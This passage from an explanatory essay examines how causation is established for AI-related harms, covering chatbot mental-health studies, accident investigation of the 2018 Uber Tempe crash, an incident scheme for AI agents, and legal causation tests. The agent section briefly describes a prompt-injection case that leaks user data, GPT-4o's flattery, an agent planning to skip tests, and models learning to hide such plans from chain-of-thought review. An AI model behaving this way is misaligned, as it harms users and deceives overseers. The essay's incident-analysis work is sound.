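Against that background, the 36 cases that Chung and colleagues found in the world's press are almost no evidence for or against the idea that chatbots raise the risk of suicide. If chatbot use raised that risk by a tenth, there would be about 2,200 extra deaths a year among American users, and nobody could identify them by reading individual case files.

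The share of deaths that follow chatbot use would be more informative. If *u* is the share of the population that uses chatbots, the share of cases among users is

*u* × RR / (*u* × RR + 1 − *u*)

With *u* at 45 percent, the share is 45 percent if the RR is 1, 55 percent if it is 1.5 and 71 percent if it is 3. A coroner who checked every suicide in a region for recent chatbot use, and compared the result with use among similar living people, could estimate the RR from the share. Checking only the deaths in which a family has found a disturbing conversation would not work, because those deaths are selected for the link under investigation.

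If only people who talked to the chatbot about suicide count as exposed, fewer cases will be coincidental, but there is a strong confounder. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that around 0.15 percent of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, which would be about 230,000 Americans a week. These people were presumably already at far higher risk than other people before those conversations. A fair comparison needs equally suicidal people who did not turn to a chatbot, and they are hard to find.

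### Reading a pile of reports

Drug-safety reviewers often have to judge whether a drug causes harm before anyone has measured the relative risk. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre uses Austin Bradford Hill's criteria to decide whether the evidence from a series of reports is strong enough to publicise. Here are his nine criteria and where the evidence on chatbots and delusions stands on each.

| Criterion | Question | Chatbots and delusions |
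|---|---|---|
| Strength | Is the risk much higher with the exposure? | Unknown |
| Consistency | Do different investigators find the link in different places? | Danish and American psychiatrists describe similar cases |
| Specificity | Does the exposure go with one kind of harm? | No; reports also cover mania, suicidal thoughts and eating disorders |
| Temporality | Did the exposure come first? | Often unclear, because early illness may drive heavy use |
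| Gradient | Does more exposure bring more harm? | Many cases involve very heavy use, which illness could also explain |
| Plausibility | Is there a credible mechanism? | Yes; chatbots tend to agree with their users |
| Coherence | Does a causal reading fit what else is known about the illness? | Broadly; agreement from others can entrench a delusion |
| Experiment | Does adding or removing the exposure change the outcome? | Trials cover loneliness and mood but not psychosis |
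| Analogy | Do similar exposures do similar harm? | Some people take on the delusions of someone close to them |

Hill did not intend his criteria to be scored, and only temporality is essential. Plausibility, coherence and analogy are the easiest to satisfy, since a clever reader can find a mechanism for almost anything. Strength, gradient and experiment would distinguish a cause from a coincidence, but a series of case reports can't show strength because it includes no healthy users.

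Regulators partly get round this with the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which uses other reports in place of people. Let *a* be the number of reports that link a product to the harm in question and *b* the number that link it to any other harm. Let *c* and *d* be the same two counts for all the comparison products. Then

PRR = [*a* / (*a* + *b*)] / [*c* / (*c* + *d*)]

Suppose a database holds 200 reports about a companion app, 30 of them about self-harm, and 4,000 reports about other apps, 200 of them about self-harm. Self-harm makes up 15 percent of the reports about the companion app and 5 percent of the reports about the others, so the PRR is 3. This is a reason to investigate, but it does not mean that the app's users harm themselves three times as often as users of the other apps. If a data leak brings in 400 complaints about the companion app's privacy, self-harm falls to 30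 of 600 reports and the PRR drops to 1, although no user's risk has changed.

The PRR is useful for drugs because doctors and companies report all kinds of reactions to all kinds of drugs through the same channels. AI incident databases lack the number of users, which is needed to calculate the RR, and routine reports of minor complaints, which are needed for the PRR. Most of their material is news, and journalists choose what is newsworthy. The outcome was fatal in 19 of the 21 press reports about minors that Chung and colleagues reviewed, compared with 17 of the 35 about adults, probably because a teenager's non-fatal crisis gets less coverage.

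The counts themselves vary with the source and the way cases are counted. Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's news monitor for American cases in 2025 in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm or failed to discourage it, and found 77 matches. Three cases remained after they removed duplicates and general articles. The AI Incident Database had 12 matches for the same year, but the estimated number of harms was between 10,014 and 110,025, almost all from two entries about large numbers of users or chatbot personas.

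Reports collected directly from the public don't show how common a harm is among all users. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use (2026)* describes 185 survey responses about mental health harms, and its raters judged that delusions were present in 102. That 55 percent describes only the people who chose to respond, and it would be the same whether they came from a thousand users or a billion.

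### Estimating exposure and harm separately

Mengesha and colleagues propose estimating two quantities for each period, the opportunities for harm and the harm itself, instead of reading trends from incident counts. Dividing the harm by the opportunities gives harm per exposure. In their example, an exposure is an American's conversation with a chatbot about suicide or self-harm, and a harm is a reply that encourages it or fails to discourage it.

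| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Bad replies (harm) | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Bad replies per conversation | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

The total number of bad replies rose, but the number per conversation fell. Mengesha and colleagues label this combination "mitigating". When they allowed for uncertainty in the four estimates, the weights were 59 percent for "mitigating", 10 percent for "escalating" and 32 percent for "unclassifiable".

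The separation improves on raw counts, but its inputs are weak. The researchers applied OpenAI's 0.15 percent to every month of both years and to every company's chatbot, so the tripling of exposure reflects only the growth in users. The rate of bad replies comes from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, so it probably overstates how often ordinary ones go wrong. The method also compares one year with another, whereas an RR compares people who use chatbots with people who don't. Finally, the estimates count bad replies as harm, so they can show that replies improved but not whether the bad ones hurt anyone.

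### What studies of chatbot users have found

OpenAI's crisis figures are the largest source of data. Besides the 0.15 percent with signs of suicidal planning, the company estimates that 0.07 percent of weekly users, and 0.01 percent of messages, show possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. With 850 million weekly users, that would be about 600,000 people. Diel, Torous and colleagues (2026) point out in *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* that these rates come from the company's own classifiers, which nobody outside has verified. Even if the rates are exact, they show how many people in crisis use ChatGPT, and there is no matching rate for people who don't. Bergson and colleagues say their Vanderbilt figure of 0.013 percent converges with OpenAI's, but theirs is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares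 of users and messages in a week.

The Danish records study shows what doctors noticed. According to Petrova's *AI and mental health* (2026), Søren Østergaard's group searched more than ten million clinical notes from September 2022 to June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings. The search found 181 notes on 126 of the nearly 54,000 patients. Two researchers read the notes and judged that chatbot use had potentially harmed 38 patients. Delusions had worsened in eleven of them, six cases involved suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and five involved eating disorders. Another 32 patients had used chatbots constructively, for instance to understand their symptoms or for company.

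The 38 patients are 0.07 percent of the total, but that is not the rate of harm. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the researchers may have missed many cases, and some of the 38 might have got worse without using a chatbot. Without a record of who else used chatbots, nobody can calculate an RR from these notes. Aarhus University's *New research* states that the study does not document a direct causal relationship. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026), an entry in its news monitor, nonetheless logs the study as an incident, on the ground that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". Counting the monitor's entries as harms would therefore include a study that did not establish direct causation.

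*Emulated trial of artificial intelligence use and subsequent depressive outcomes* (Perlis, Gunning and colleagues, 2026) analysed an American survey as if it had been a trial, weighting the answers to make frequent users of AI comparable with other people. Later depressive symptoms did not differ significantly between the two groups (a gap of −0.18 points on a 27-point scale, with a confidence interval from −0.94 to 0.59). That makes a large average effect unlikely, although only 16 percent of the original participants returned for the follow-up. The result is much weaker evidence about rare harm, because if one user in a thousand got worse by ten points, the average would change by only 0.01 points.

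Randomised trials deal with the possibility that illness leads to chatbot use, because chance decides who is exposed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, in effect ran a dechallenge on a group. They assigned 625 ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for productivity, to give up AI assistants for either fourteen days or one day. Loneliness fell by 0.10 standard deviations more in the fourteen-day group, a small effect, and its members met more people in person. Emotional state and general well-being did not change significantly. Participants knew which group they were in and rated their own loneliness, and 26 percent of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey, compared with 14 percent of the fourteen-day group. The trial is fair evidence that everyday AI use makes people slightly lonelier, but it isn't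 evidence about delusions.

Two other trials added exposure instead of removing it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted a model's activations to make it act more or less like a friend to its users. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The friendlier versions left people about six points sadder on a 100-point scale when conversations ended, and attachment peaked at a moderate dose. A harm can therefore depend on dose without rising steadily with it. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a smaller trial in which 183 people either chatted with an AI companion or played word games every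 day for 21 days. The two groups did not differ overall in loneliness or social health.

None of these trials assigned anyone to the kind of use described in the psychiatric cases, with thousands of messages and lost sleep, and an ethics committee would be unlikely to allow it. Trials would also have to be very large. At 20 psychotic episodes per 100,000 people a year, the chance of even one episode in a two-week trial of 625 people is about 1 in 200. If the RR were 1.5, a year-long trial with 100,000 people in each group would still yield only about 20 cases in one group and 30 in the other, a difference that could easily arise by chance. Comparing newly ill patients with similar healthy people would take far fewer participants, but interviewers would have to ask both groups the same questions about chatbot use, and ask the patients about the weeks before their first symptoms.

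## Contributing factors in accident investigation

An accident investigator usually has only one wreck to study, while an epidemiologist needs many cases to find a cause. But the investigator often knows far more about the wreck than a doctor knows about a patient, because recorders, witnesses and broken parts provide evidence of what happened in the last minutes before the accident.

Investigators also have a different purpose from courts. Under the international rules for aviation, the only aim of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to apportion blame or liability. One reason is that people who expect punishment keep quiet. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigates aviation, marine and rail accidents. According to its *Analysis, Causality and Proof in Safety Investigations* (2008), witnesses must answer questions even if the answers incriminate them. In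 return, interviews are confidential, reports name no individuals, and nobody can use a report in a civil or criminal case.

Blame also tends to lead to the wrong fix. If an exhausted ship's mate runs a vessel aground, dismissing him leaves his successor with the same exhausting shift roster.

### The Australian definition

The Bureau starts with *safety factors*, which are events or conditions that increase risk. A safety factor is a *contributing factor* if, without it, at least one of these would probably be true:

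- the accident would not have happened;
- the harm would not have happened or would have been less serious;
- another contributing factor would not have occurred or existed.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's (ATSB) definition of a contributing factor is the but-for test with two changes. It includes factors that only made the harm worse or only led to another factor, and it excludes factors that didn't raise the risk. Suppose a train leaves ten minutes late because its driver was late, and it hits a bus at a level crossing. The train would have missed the bus if the driver had been on time, but lateness doesn't make trains more dangerous, so the ATSB would not count the driver's lateness as a contributing factor.

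In a harder example from the ATSB, a crew takes off in a 25-knot crosswind although the limit is 20, and the aircraft hits objects that maintenance workers left on the runway. The decision to take off increased risk, and the collision would not have happened without it. The ATSB still doesn't count the decision as a contributing factor, because it has no "meaningful relationship" to the accident, but concedes that the definition doesn't state this requirement. Investigators have to supply it from their knowledge of how such accidents happen.

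Each candidate factor must pass two tests. The test for existence establishes whether the factor was present. Yawning, or a record of little sleep, is evidence that someone was tired. If there were toxic fumes in a cabin, people should have coughed. Investigators must avoid circular reasoning, such as using a pilot's ignorance to prove poor training and then using the poor training to prove the ignorance.

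The test for influence establishes whether the factor had any effect. Some of its criteria resemble those that drug reviewers use. Investigators check whether the factor came early enough, whether it was strong enough, whether other explanations fit, and whether the problem could have caused the factor instead. They also check for reversibility, the equivalent of dechallenge. If a navigation instrument stops malfunctioning when a passenger switches off an electronic device, the device probably disturbed it. Investigators set out the evidence for and against each factor in a table and make a judgement, rather than adding up points as on the Naranjo scale.

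"Probably" means a likelihood of more than 66 percent. The ATSB first chose 75 percent, then lowered the threshold to two in three when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gave that meaning to "likely" in 2007. It now uses the Panel's scale of likelihood terms. The ATSB's *Investigation report terminology* now gives the threshold as "66% or more" and places it between the civil courts' balance of probabilities and the criminal courts' "beyond reasonable doubt".

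A safety factor that doesn't meet the test for a contributing factor can still appear in a report as an "other factor that increased risk". Suppose a roster demanded excessive hours but nobody can show that fatigue affected the crew on the day. The roster is still dangerous, and the Bureau can still press the operator to change it. The label doesn't rule out that the roster contributed, because, like the Naranjo scale's "possible", it covers both factors that probably played no part and factors for which the evidence was too weak to decide.

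### A coroner objects to the threshold

In May 2005 a Metro 23 turboprop flew into terrain near Lockhart River in Queensland, and the accident became an early test of the ATSB's new method. There was no cockpit voice recording, and the ATSB declined to find that poor teamwork in the cockpit had contributed, although it thought many experts would consider that likely. It did find that limitations in how the Civil Aviation Safety Authority, Australia's aviation regulator, oversaw operators had contributed to the regulator's failure to detect problems in the airline's safety management.

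At the inquest the regulator argued that 66 percent was too low. The state coroner praised the investigation in general but thought that nobody can gauge deductions about human behaviour so precisely. He also saw no good reason to require the same certainty for every finding. Australian courts follow the Briginshaw principle, named after a 1938 case, under which a more serious allegation needs stronger evidence.

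The Bureau replied that 66 percent only shows roughly what "probably" means, and that a court deciding what is "more likely than not" has the same difficulty. That seems right, and dropping the number would hide the vagueness without reducing it.

The Bureau's answer on serious findings depends more on how the findings are used. If two crews made the same mistake and, by luck, only one aircraft crashed fatally, the Briginshaw principle would require stronger evidence to list the mistake as contributing to the fatal crash. Anyone who later counted mistakes across accidents would then get distorted totals. The Bureau makes exceptions for grave matters such as sabotage and suicide. The argument is strong for a body that looks for patterns across accidents and keeps its reports out of court, but much weaker for a company or regulator that has to publish a finding about a named firm. *Defensible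 Analysis* (Rosenkrans, 2008) reports that the coroner and a government review both found most of the criticism of the method unwarranted.

In its April 2007 report, the Bureau claimed that the regulator's shortcomings influenced the airline's management, which influenced conditions on board, which influenced the crew. That day, months before the coroner's findings, the regulator's chief executive told the media that he did not accept that his agency had "caused the errors on the flight deck", which the Bureau had never claimed.

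### What a long chain does to the odds

This misunderstanding comes from the last clause of the definition, under which a factor counts if it probably led to another contributing factor. The Bureau calls this judging *link by link*, as opposed to judging each factor *relative to the occurrence*. In its example of the exhausted mate, the roster probably led to his fatigue, which probably led to his mistake, so the roster contributed to the grounding.

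If each link between a factor and an accident has a 0.7 chance of having mattered, and the links are independent, then in a chain of two links the chance that both mattered is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. With three links it is 0.34. A remote factor can therefore pass the test at each link and still probably not have made the difference to the accident.

| Links in the chain | Overall chance if each link is 0.7 | Overall chance if each link is 0.9 | Chance each link needs for an overall 0.5 |
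|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.24 | 0.66 | 0.84 |

The ATSB did the same calculation for two links, using its own minimum probability for each, and got 45 percent. It notes that each link will often be stronger than the minimum, and accepts that for some remote factors an investigator can say only that the accident "may" not have happened without them.

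The result depends on whether the links are independent. If the mate was close to collapse, it is more likely both that the roster caused his fatigue and that his fatigue caused the mistake, so the two links tend to hold or fail together. For two links of 0.7, the chance that both held can be anywhere from 0.4 to 0.7, depending on how strongly they are correlated. A factor may also contribute to the accident by several routes. If the same roster left the bridge without a lookout, and that route is independent of the first and also has a chance of 0.49, the chance that at least one route was unbroken is 1 − 0.51² = 0.74.

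The Bureau accepts weak overall connections because the factors most worth fixing are usually the hardest to prove. Correcting one faulty landing procedure helps one type of aircraft at one airline, whereas correcting how the airline writes procedures helps its whole fleet. But an investigator who insists on proof that each factor contributed to the occurrence itself will usually stop at the pilot or the broken part. The standard of proof for each link also affects how far an investigation reaches. The Bureau contrasts the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, who accepts links that are more likely than not and traces accidents back to senior management, with the computer scientist Peter Ladkin, who requires near certainty and seldom gets that far.

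The link-by-link method is sound for deciding what to repair. A 34 percent chance that a roster led to a grounding is good reason to change the roster, since an unnecessary change does little harm, but it is a poor basis for saying that the roster caused the grounding.

The difference between judging each link and judging the whole chain will matter for AI systems, whose causal chains are long. Suppose a developer cut short its medical testing, which led its system to give a man the wrong reply about chest pain, which led him to stay at home, which led to heart damage. If each link has a probability of 0.7, there is a 0.34 chance that the damage would have been avoided with full testing. An investigator working link by link would list the shortened testing as a contributing factor, and many readers would conclude that the man would be healthy if the developer had finished its tests. A report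 can prevent this by giving an estimate for the whole chain beside its findings on the links.

### Tempe, 18 March 2018

The best-documented death involving an AI system that acted directly in the world is still a road accident. A Volvo SUV that Uber had converted into a self-driving test vehicle hit and killed a 49-year-old woman at night in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. An Uber employee sat in the driver's seat to supervise. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) uses the car's data to reconstruct what the software did.

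| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for the woman | Software's prediction or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and moving along the next lane |
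| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; emergency, braking suppressed |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds, gentle slowdown planned |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | – | Operator takes the wheel |

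The sensors detected the woman early, and the software tracked her until the crash, but it failed to predict her path. Whenever it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it repeatedly treated her as a new object with no history of movement. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would travel along that lane. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk, but only from movement observed while the label stayed "pedestrian", and it never gave her that label. The car slowed slightly only because it was approaching a planned right turn.

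Uber's braking rules then used up most of the remaining time. The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required more than 7 metres per second squared of deceleration (about 0.7 g), or a faster build-up of braking than 5 metres per second cubed. In an emergency it delayed braking for one second, without alerting the operator, because Uber worried that false alarms would cause violent stops. If braking within those limits could still prevent the crash after that second, the car would brake. If not, it would sound an alert and slow gently, even if braking hard would have made the crash less severe.

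The one-second pause made little difference on its own, but the pause and the software's limits on braking together made a large one. A rough calculation from the recorded speeds puts the car about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began. If the software had braked at once but kept its limit on how quickly braking could build up, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph. The police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road. With braking that hard and a lag of 0.3 seconds, it would have hit her at about 20 mph instead of the actual 39, and she might have survived.

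### The safeguards that had gone

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had put at the bottom of the centre console. She spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone. She looked down 6 seconds before impact and up again about 1 second before it. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the system's status, but the tablet's data contained no interactions at that time. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

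The operator had completed the same route 73 times with the automation on. People are bad at monitoring reliable machines, and they get worse at it the more rarely the machine fails. Researchers call this automation complacency. Uber had done little to counter it. About five months before the crash, the company had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. Cameras recorded the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings.

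Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brakes could not resolve conflicting commands. Volvo simulated the crash with its system on, varying the woman's movement in 20 ways. The car missed her in 17 simulations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed perfect sensors. However, Thatcham, a British research centre, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy pushing a bicycle, and a standard Volvo either missed the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. After the crash, Uber changed its radar frequency so that both systems could run together.

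### One probable cause

The NTSB names a *probable cause* for each accident and then lists contributing factors. For the Tempe crash, the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automation because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, all of which the board traced to a poor safety culture. The board also listed the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and the Arizona transportation department's insufficient oversight of testing.

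The software's failure to recognise her appears in neither list, but it would almost certainly qualify as a contributing factor under the Australian definition. The car's data prove that the failure happened. If the software had predicted, when the car was 3.9 seconds and 74 metres away, that she would keep walking, the car could have stopped with a deceleration of about 2.7 metres per second squared, well under half of the system's limit. The restriction on hard braking would probably qualify too, because without it the harm would probably have been less serious.

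The board's findings include the misclassification, but as a limitation whose risk Uber "did not adequately manage". The board reasoned that software under development will fail in one way or another, so safety depends on the layers of protection around it. This reasoning is sensible as a guide to prevention. Changing the software to account for pedestrians who cross mid-block would prevent a repeat of this crash, whereas a second operator and working emergency brakes would also help when the software fails in some new way. Five of the board's six recommendations went to regulators and state authorities, and the other was for Uber to finish building a safety management system.

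However, when this reasoning is used to identify what contributed to an accident, a system's failures oddly count for less the more they are expected. Investigators treat an expected failure as background and assign the cause to whoever should have guarded against it. A chatbot developer that warns users about mistakes could use the same reasoning to keep a wrong answer out of an incident report. A database built from probable causes alone would attribute the Tempe crash only to a distracted driver.

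Marc Green, who writes about human error in accidents, criticizes the board's choice of the operator as the probable cause. He argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the board explains at length that people cannot stay alert in such a job, then names the person who did not stay alert as the cause. He thinks the board followed a tradition of calling whatever came last the probable cause and everything earlier a contributing factor.

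Green's complaint about the inconsistency is fair, but his explanation doesn't fit the timeline. The operator looked down 6 seconds before the impact, which was before the braking pause and before the woman's last steps into the car's lane. The board seems instead to have named the last person whose job was to prevent the crash, which is closer to a judgement about duty than about causes. Green also writes that the software finally identified the woman as a pedestrian, but its last label was "bicycle". His own alternative, asking who had the most time and knowledge to avoid the crash, also ranks people by responsibility, and it puts the pedestrian and Uber ahead of the operator.

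The ATSB rejects any ranking of contributing factors. Different parties have different reasons for calling a factor the most important, and choosing the closest or most certain factor nearly always singles out an individual at the controls. The ATSB cites a study in which few of the factors in American commercial aviation accident reports concerned safeguards or organisations, although the study can't show whether naming a single probable cause was the reason. It also quotes a review by the research organisation RAND, which found that lawyers treat the NTSB's findings as a "roadmap to liability" and that the NTSB tends to demand more certainty when an accident gets more publicity. Lawyers can read an NTSB report, but by law nobody may use it as evidence in a damages suit over the accident it describes.

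A single sentence does have the advantage of being easy to report. Responding to the Bureau's method, the Australian regulator pointed out that a press release or a few seconds of television can't convey a diagram of dozens of factors. If the board doesn't supply a short answer, journalists will write their own. But a short answer doesn't have to blame a single person. The board's manual, as RAND quotes it, allows a probable cause to be a "collective sequence" of conditions and events. The board could have written that the software failed to predict the woman's path and that Uber relied on one unsupervised operator to catch such failures. Investigators trying to prevent the next crash don't need to divide the fault by percentage, as a jury may have to.

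### Maps of control

Two other methods replace the chain with a diagram of who was supposed to control what. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed one of them, AcciMap, in the 1990s. The investigator draws horizontal layers, with government at the top, followed by regulators, company management, technical and operational management, the people and processes at the scene, and finally equipment and surroundings. The investigator places each decision or event in its layer and draws arrows to whatever it influenced. One decision can have many arrows, so the map can show that removing the second operator both left Uber's cars with less protection against inattention and gave the remaining operator more to do.

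An AcciMap is made of causal links, so uncertainty compounds along each chain. A path from a governor's office to a car in Tempe passes through four or five layers, and the drawing doesn't show whether each arrow is nearly certain or a guess. In maps of this kind, Hopkins required each link to be more likely than not. Under that standard, the chance that a whole chain of four links holds could be as low as about 6 percent.

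CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory), by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, goes further from the chain. Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. Every controller, whether a program, a person or an agency, acts on a process according to its picture of that process, and gets feedback that keeps the picture up to date. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, even if no part has broken. A CAST analysis has five parts:

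1. Describe the accident, the hazard and the safety limits that the system should have respected.
2. Draw the control structure that existed to enforce those limits.
3. For each controller, set out its responsibilities, its contribution to the loss, and why its actions made sense with the information it had.
4. Look for weaknesses of the whole structure, such as poor communication or gradual change.
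5. Recommend improvements.

The NTSB's facts about Tempe fit this form easily.

| Controller | What it had to control | How control failed |
|---|---|---|
| Driving software | The car's distance from people | Its picture of the road had her standing still or moving along the next lane |
| Operator | The car, whenever the software failed | She was looking at a phone, and the software gave no alert until 0.2 seconds before impact |
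| Uber's supervisors | The operators' attention | They rarely watched the recordings |
| Uber's management | The number of independent safeguards | It cut the crew to one and left Volvo's braking off |
| Arizona | The conditions for testing on its roads | It required no application or safety plan for cars with a person on board |

The table lists the software's failure and the operator's in separate rows, so investigators don't have to decide which was the "real" cause. Requiring them to explain why each action made sense also accounts for complacency better than a finding of inattention does, because the explanation includes 73 uneventful trips.

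CAST has no test of influence. It shows that Arizona's control was weak, but not whether stricter control would have saved the woman's life. An application process might have led Uber to keep two operators, or Uber might have written a persuasive plan and tested in the same way. CAST also has no threshold of proof and no natural stopping point. In 2008, the ATSB considered "systemic" accident models of this general kind and found their descriptions obscure and short of worked examples. Leveson's later handbook fixes much of that problem. An investigator can use CAST to find candidate factors and the Australian tests to decide which of them contributed.

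### Incidents involving AI agents

An AI agent is a system that carries out tasks by acting through tools such as a web browser or a bank account. Agents can do harm with nobody in the driver's seat, and investigators need to know where to look for the reason. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a scheme that borrows from aviation, where a widely used classification runs from organisational influences through supervision and working conditions to the unsafe act itself. Their scheme has three kinds of factor:

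- *System factors* are the same in every use of the agent. They include training data and human feedback, training methods, the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools.
- *Contextual factors* belong to the particular occasion. They include an ambiguous task, a tool that is broken or has more access than the task needs, and false or malicious information.
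- *Cognitive errors* are failures in the agent's own processing, when it misses something, misunderstands it, chooses badly or carries out an action wrongly.

System and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors, which lead to the incident. Suppose an agent reads a web page that contains hidden instructions and sends its user's private data to a stranger. The malicious page is a contextual factor, the lack of a filter on incoming text is a system factor, and mistaking the page's text for an order from the user is a cognitive error. Each may need a different fix, often by a different party.

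In one example of a system factor, OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o made the model flatter users excessively. The company concluded that several changes that had looked beneficial separately may have caused the problem in combination. Such combinations are a problem for any test that removes one factor at a time, because each change could seem harmless when tried alone.

The researchers present the scheme as a way to produce hypotheses. It has no counterpart to the ATSB's test of influence, so an investigator who finds a poor system prompt must still establish that a better one would have changed what the agent did. The scheme also concentrates on the agent and its immediate surroundings. In principle, the researchers trace incidents back to organisational practices, but a decision like Uber's to remove the second operator has no obvious place among the three categories, although it probably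 mattered as much in the Tempe crash as anything in the software.

The scheme is most useful for linking each hypothesis to the records that could test it. Ezell and colleagues name three groups of records: logs of the agent's activity, documentation of the system and access to it, and information about the tools the agent used. They distinguish what an incident report should contain from what developers and firms that deploy agents should keep and give investigators on request. Public incident databases mostly lack these records because companies report voluntarily and the records can be private or commercially sensitive.

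The logs would include the agent's chain of thought, the working notes that a model writes before it acts. In one evaluation, an OpenAI agent's notes showed that it planned to cheat by skipping the tests its code had to pass. But Ezell and colleagues cite a finding that training a model not to write such thoughts can teach it to hide the behaviour instead. Notes that contain a plan to cheat are therefore strong evidence, but innocent-looking notes are much weaker evidence. How much weaker depends on how the developer trained the model, so an investigator needs the training documentation to interpret the log. The tool records matter because a web page that misled an agent may later change, and only a copy saved at the time can show what the agent read.

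## Factual cause and proximate cause in law

A court has a narrower job than an accident investigator, because it has to decide whether one named defendant must compensate one claimant. Lawyers split the causal part of that decision in two. *Cause in fact* is whether the defendant's conduct or product contributed to the injury at all. *Proximate cause* limits the resulting harms for which the defendant is legally responsible, and it is largely a matter of policy. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 430. Causation* (2025), a model jury instruction with notes, quotes a court's explanation that a limit is necessary because the factual causes of any event go back to the dawn of humanity.

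### Proof on the balance of probabilities

In a civil claim, the claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not, a standard that English lawyers call the balance of probabilities. If the probabilities are evenly balanced, the judge must direct a verdict for the defendant, according to the Californian notes. The claimant doesn't have to exclude every other explanation. Jurors may rely on common experience, but they need expert testimony when the causal question goes beyond it. For example, they would need an expert on whether months of flattery can bring on psychosis, but not on whether a woman who reads "add vinegar" is likely to do so.

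The claimant has to connect the careless conduct to the injury itself. In principle, it is therefore not enough to judge each link in the causal chain separately, as Australian accident investigators do, because a chain of probable links can be improbable as a whole. Juries rarely multiply the probabilities, so a persuasive story can succeed even when the combined probability is too low.

Courts still usually use the but-for test to decide cause in fact, and they depart from it mainly when it would defeat a claim that seems plainly just.

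### Substantial factor in California

Under the Judicial Council of California's model jury instruction, a factor is substantial if a reasonable person would think it contributed to the harm. It must be more than remote or trivial, but it need not be the only cause. An optional final sentence adds the but-for test, and judges omit it when two independent forces were each enough to cause the harm. The woman who read both the chatbot's recipe for bleach and vinegar and the forum post could therefore win, because the jury would not be told to reject her claim if the post alone would have led to the same harm.

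The word "substantial" in the substantial factor test was meant to help claimants, but defendants whose conduct was clearly a but-for cause have used it to argue that their part was too small to count. The California Supreme Court's *Rutherford v. Owens-Illinois, Inc* (1997) rejects that use and requires only a contribution that is "more than negligible or theoretical".

Charles Rutherford worked for 40 years at a naval shipyard, where he breathed asbestos dust from many manufacturers' products. He also smoked about a pack of cigarettes a day for some 30 years, and he died of lung cancer. Owens-Illinois had made one of the insulation products used at the shipyard. Nobody could tell whose fibres had started the tumour, or whether a few fibres start such a cancer or all of them contribute. The court held that his family didn't have to settle either question. They only had to show that exposure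 to the company's product was, in reasonable medical probability, a substantial factor in the total dose he inhaled and hence in his *risk* of cancer. The jury put the company's share at 1.2 percent, and the court let the finding of causation stand.

The trial judge had gone further and made the company prove that its product was not a cause. The California Supreme Court held that this was a harmless error. It compared the case with *Summers v. Tice* (1948), in which two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man and one pellet hit his eye. Both hunters were in court and equally careless, and one of them had certainly done it, but the victim could not show which. The court reasoned that a defendant should have to prove that it did not cause the harm only in such circumstances. Suppose the woman had asked two chatbots, both had recommended the mixture, and she had followed one of them but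 could not remember which. If both logs were lost, her case would be much like *Summers*. The resemblance is much weaker if she might instead have followed the forum post and its writer is not in court.

Under *Rutherford*, a claimant does not have to identify which asbestos fibre caused the cancer, and by analogy a claimant might not have to identify which of thousands of chatbot messages caused the harm. But experts on both sides in that case agreed that the risk of cancer rises with the total dose, and no comparable evidence exists for chatbots and psychosis. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 435. Causation for Asbestos-Related Cancer Claims* (2025), which gives jurors the *Rutherford* rule, also applies only to asbestos cancers, so a claimant against a chatbot developer would have to persuade a court to extend the rule.

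### Material contribution in England

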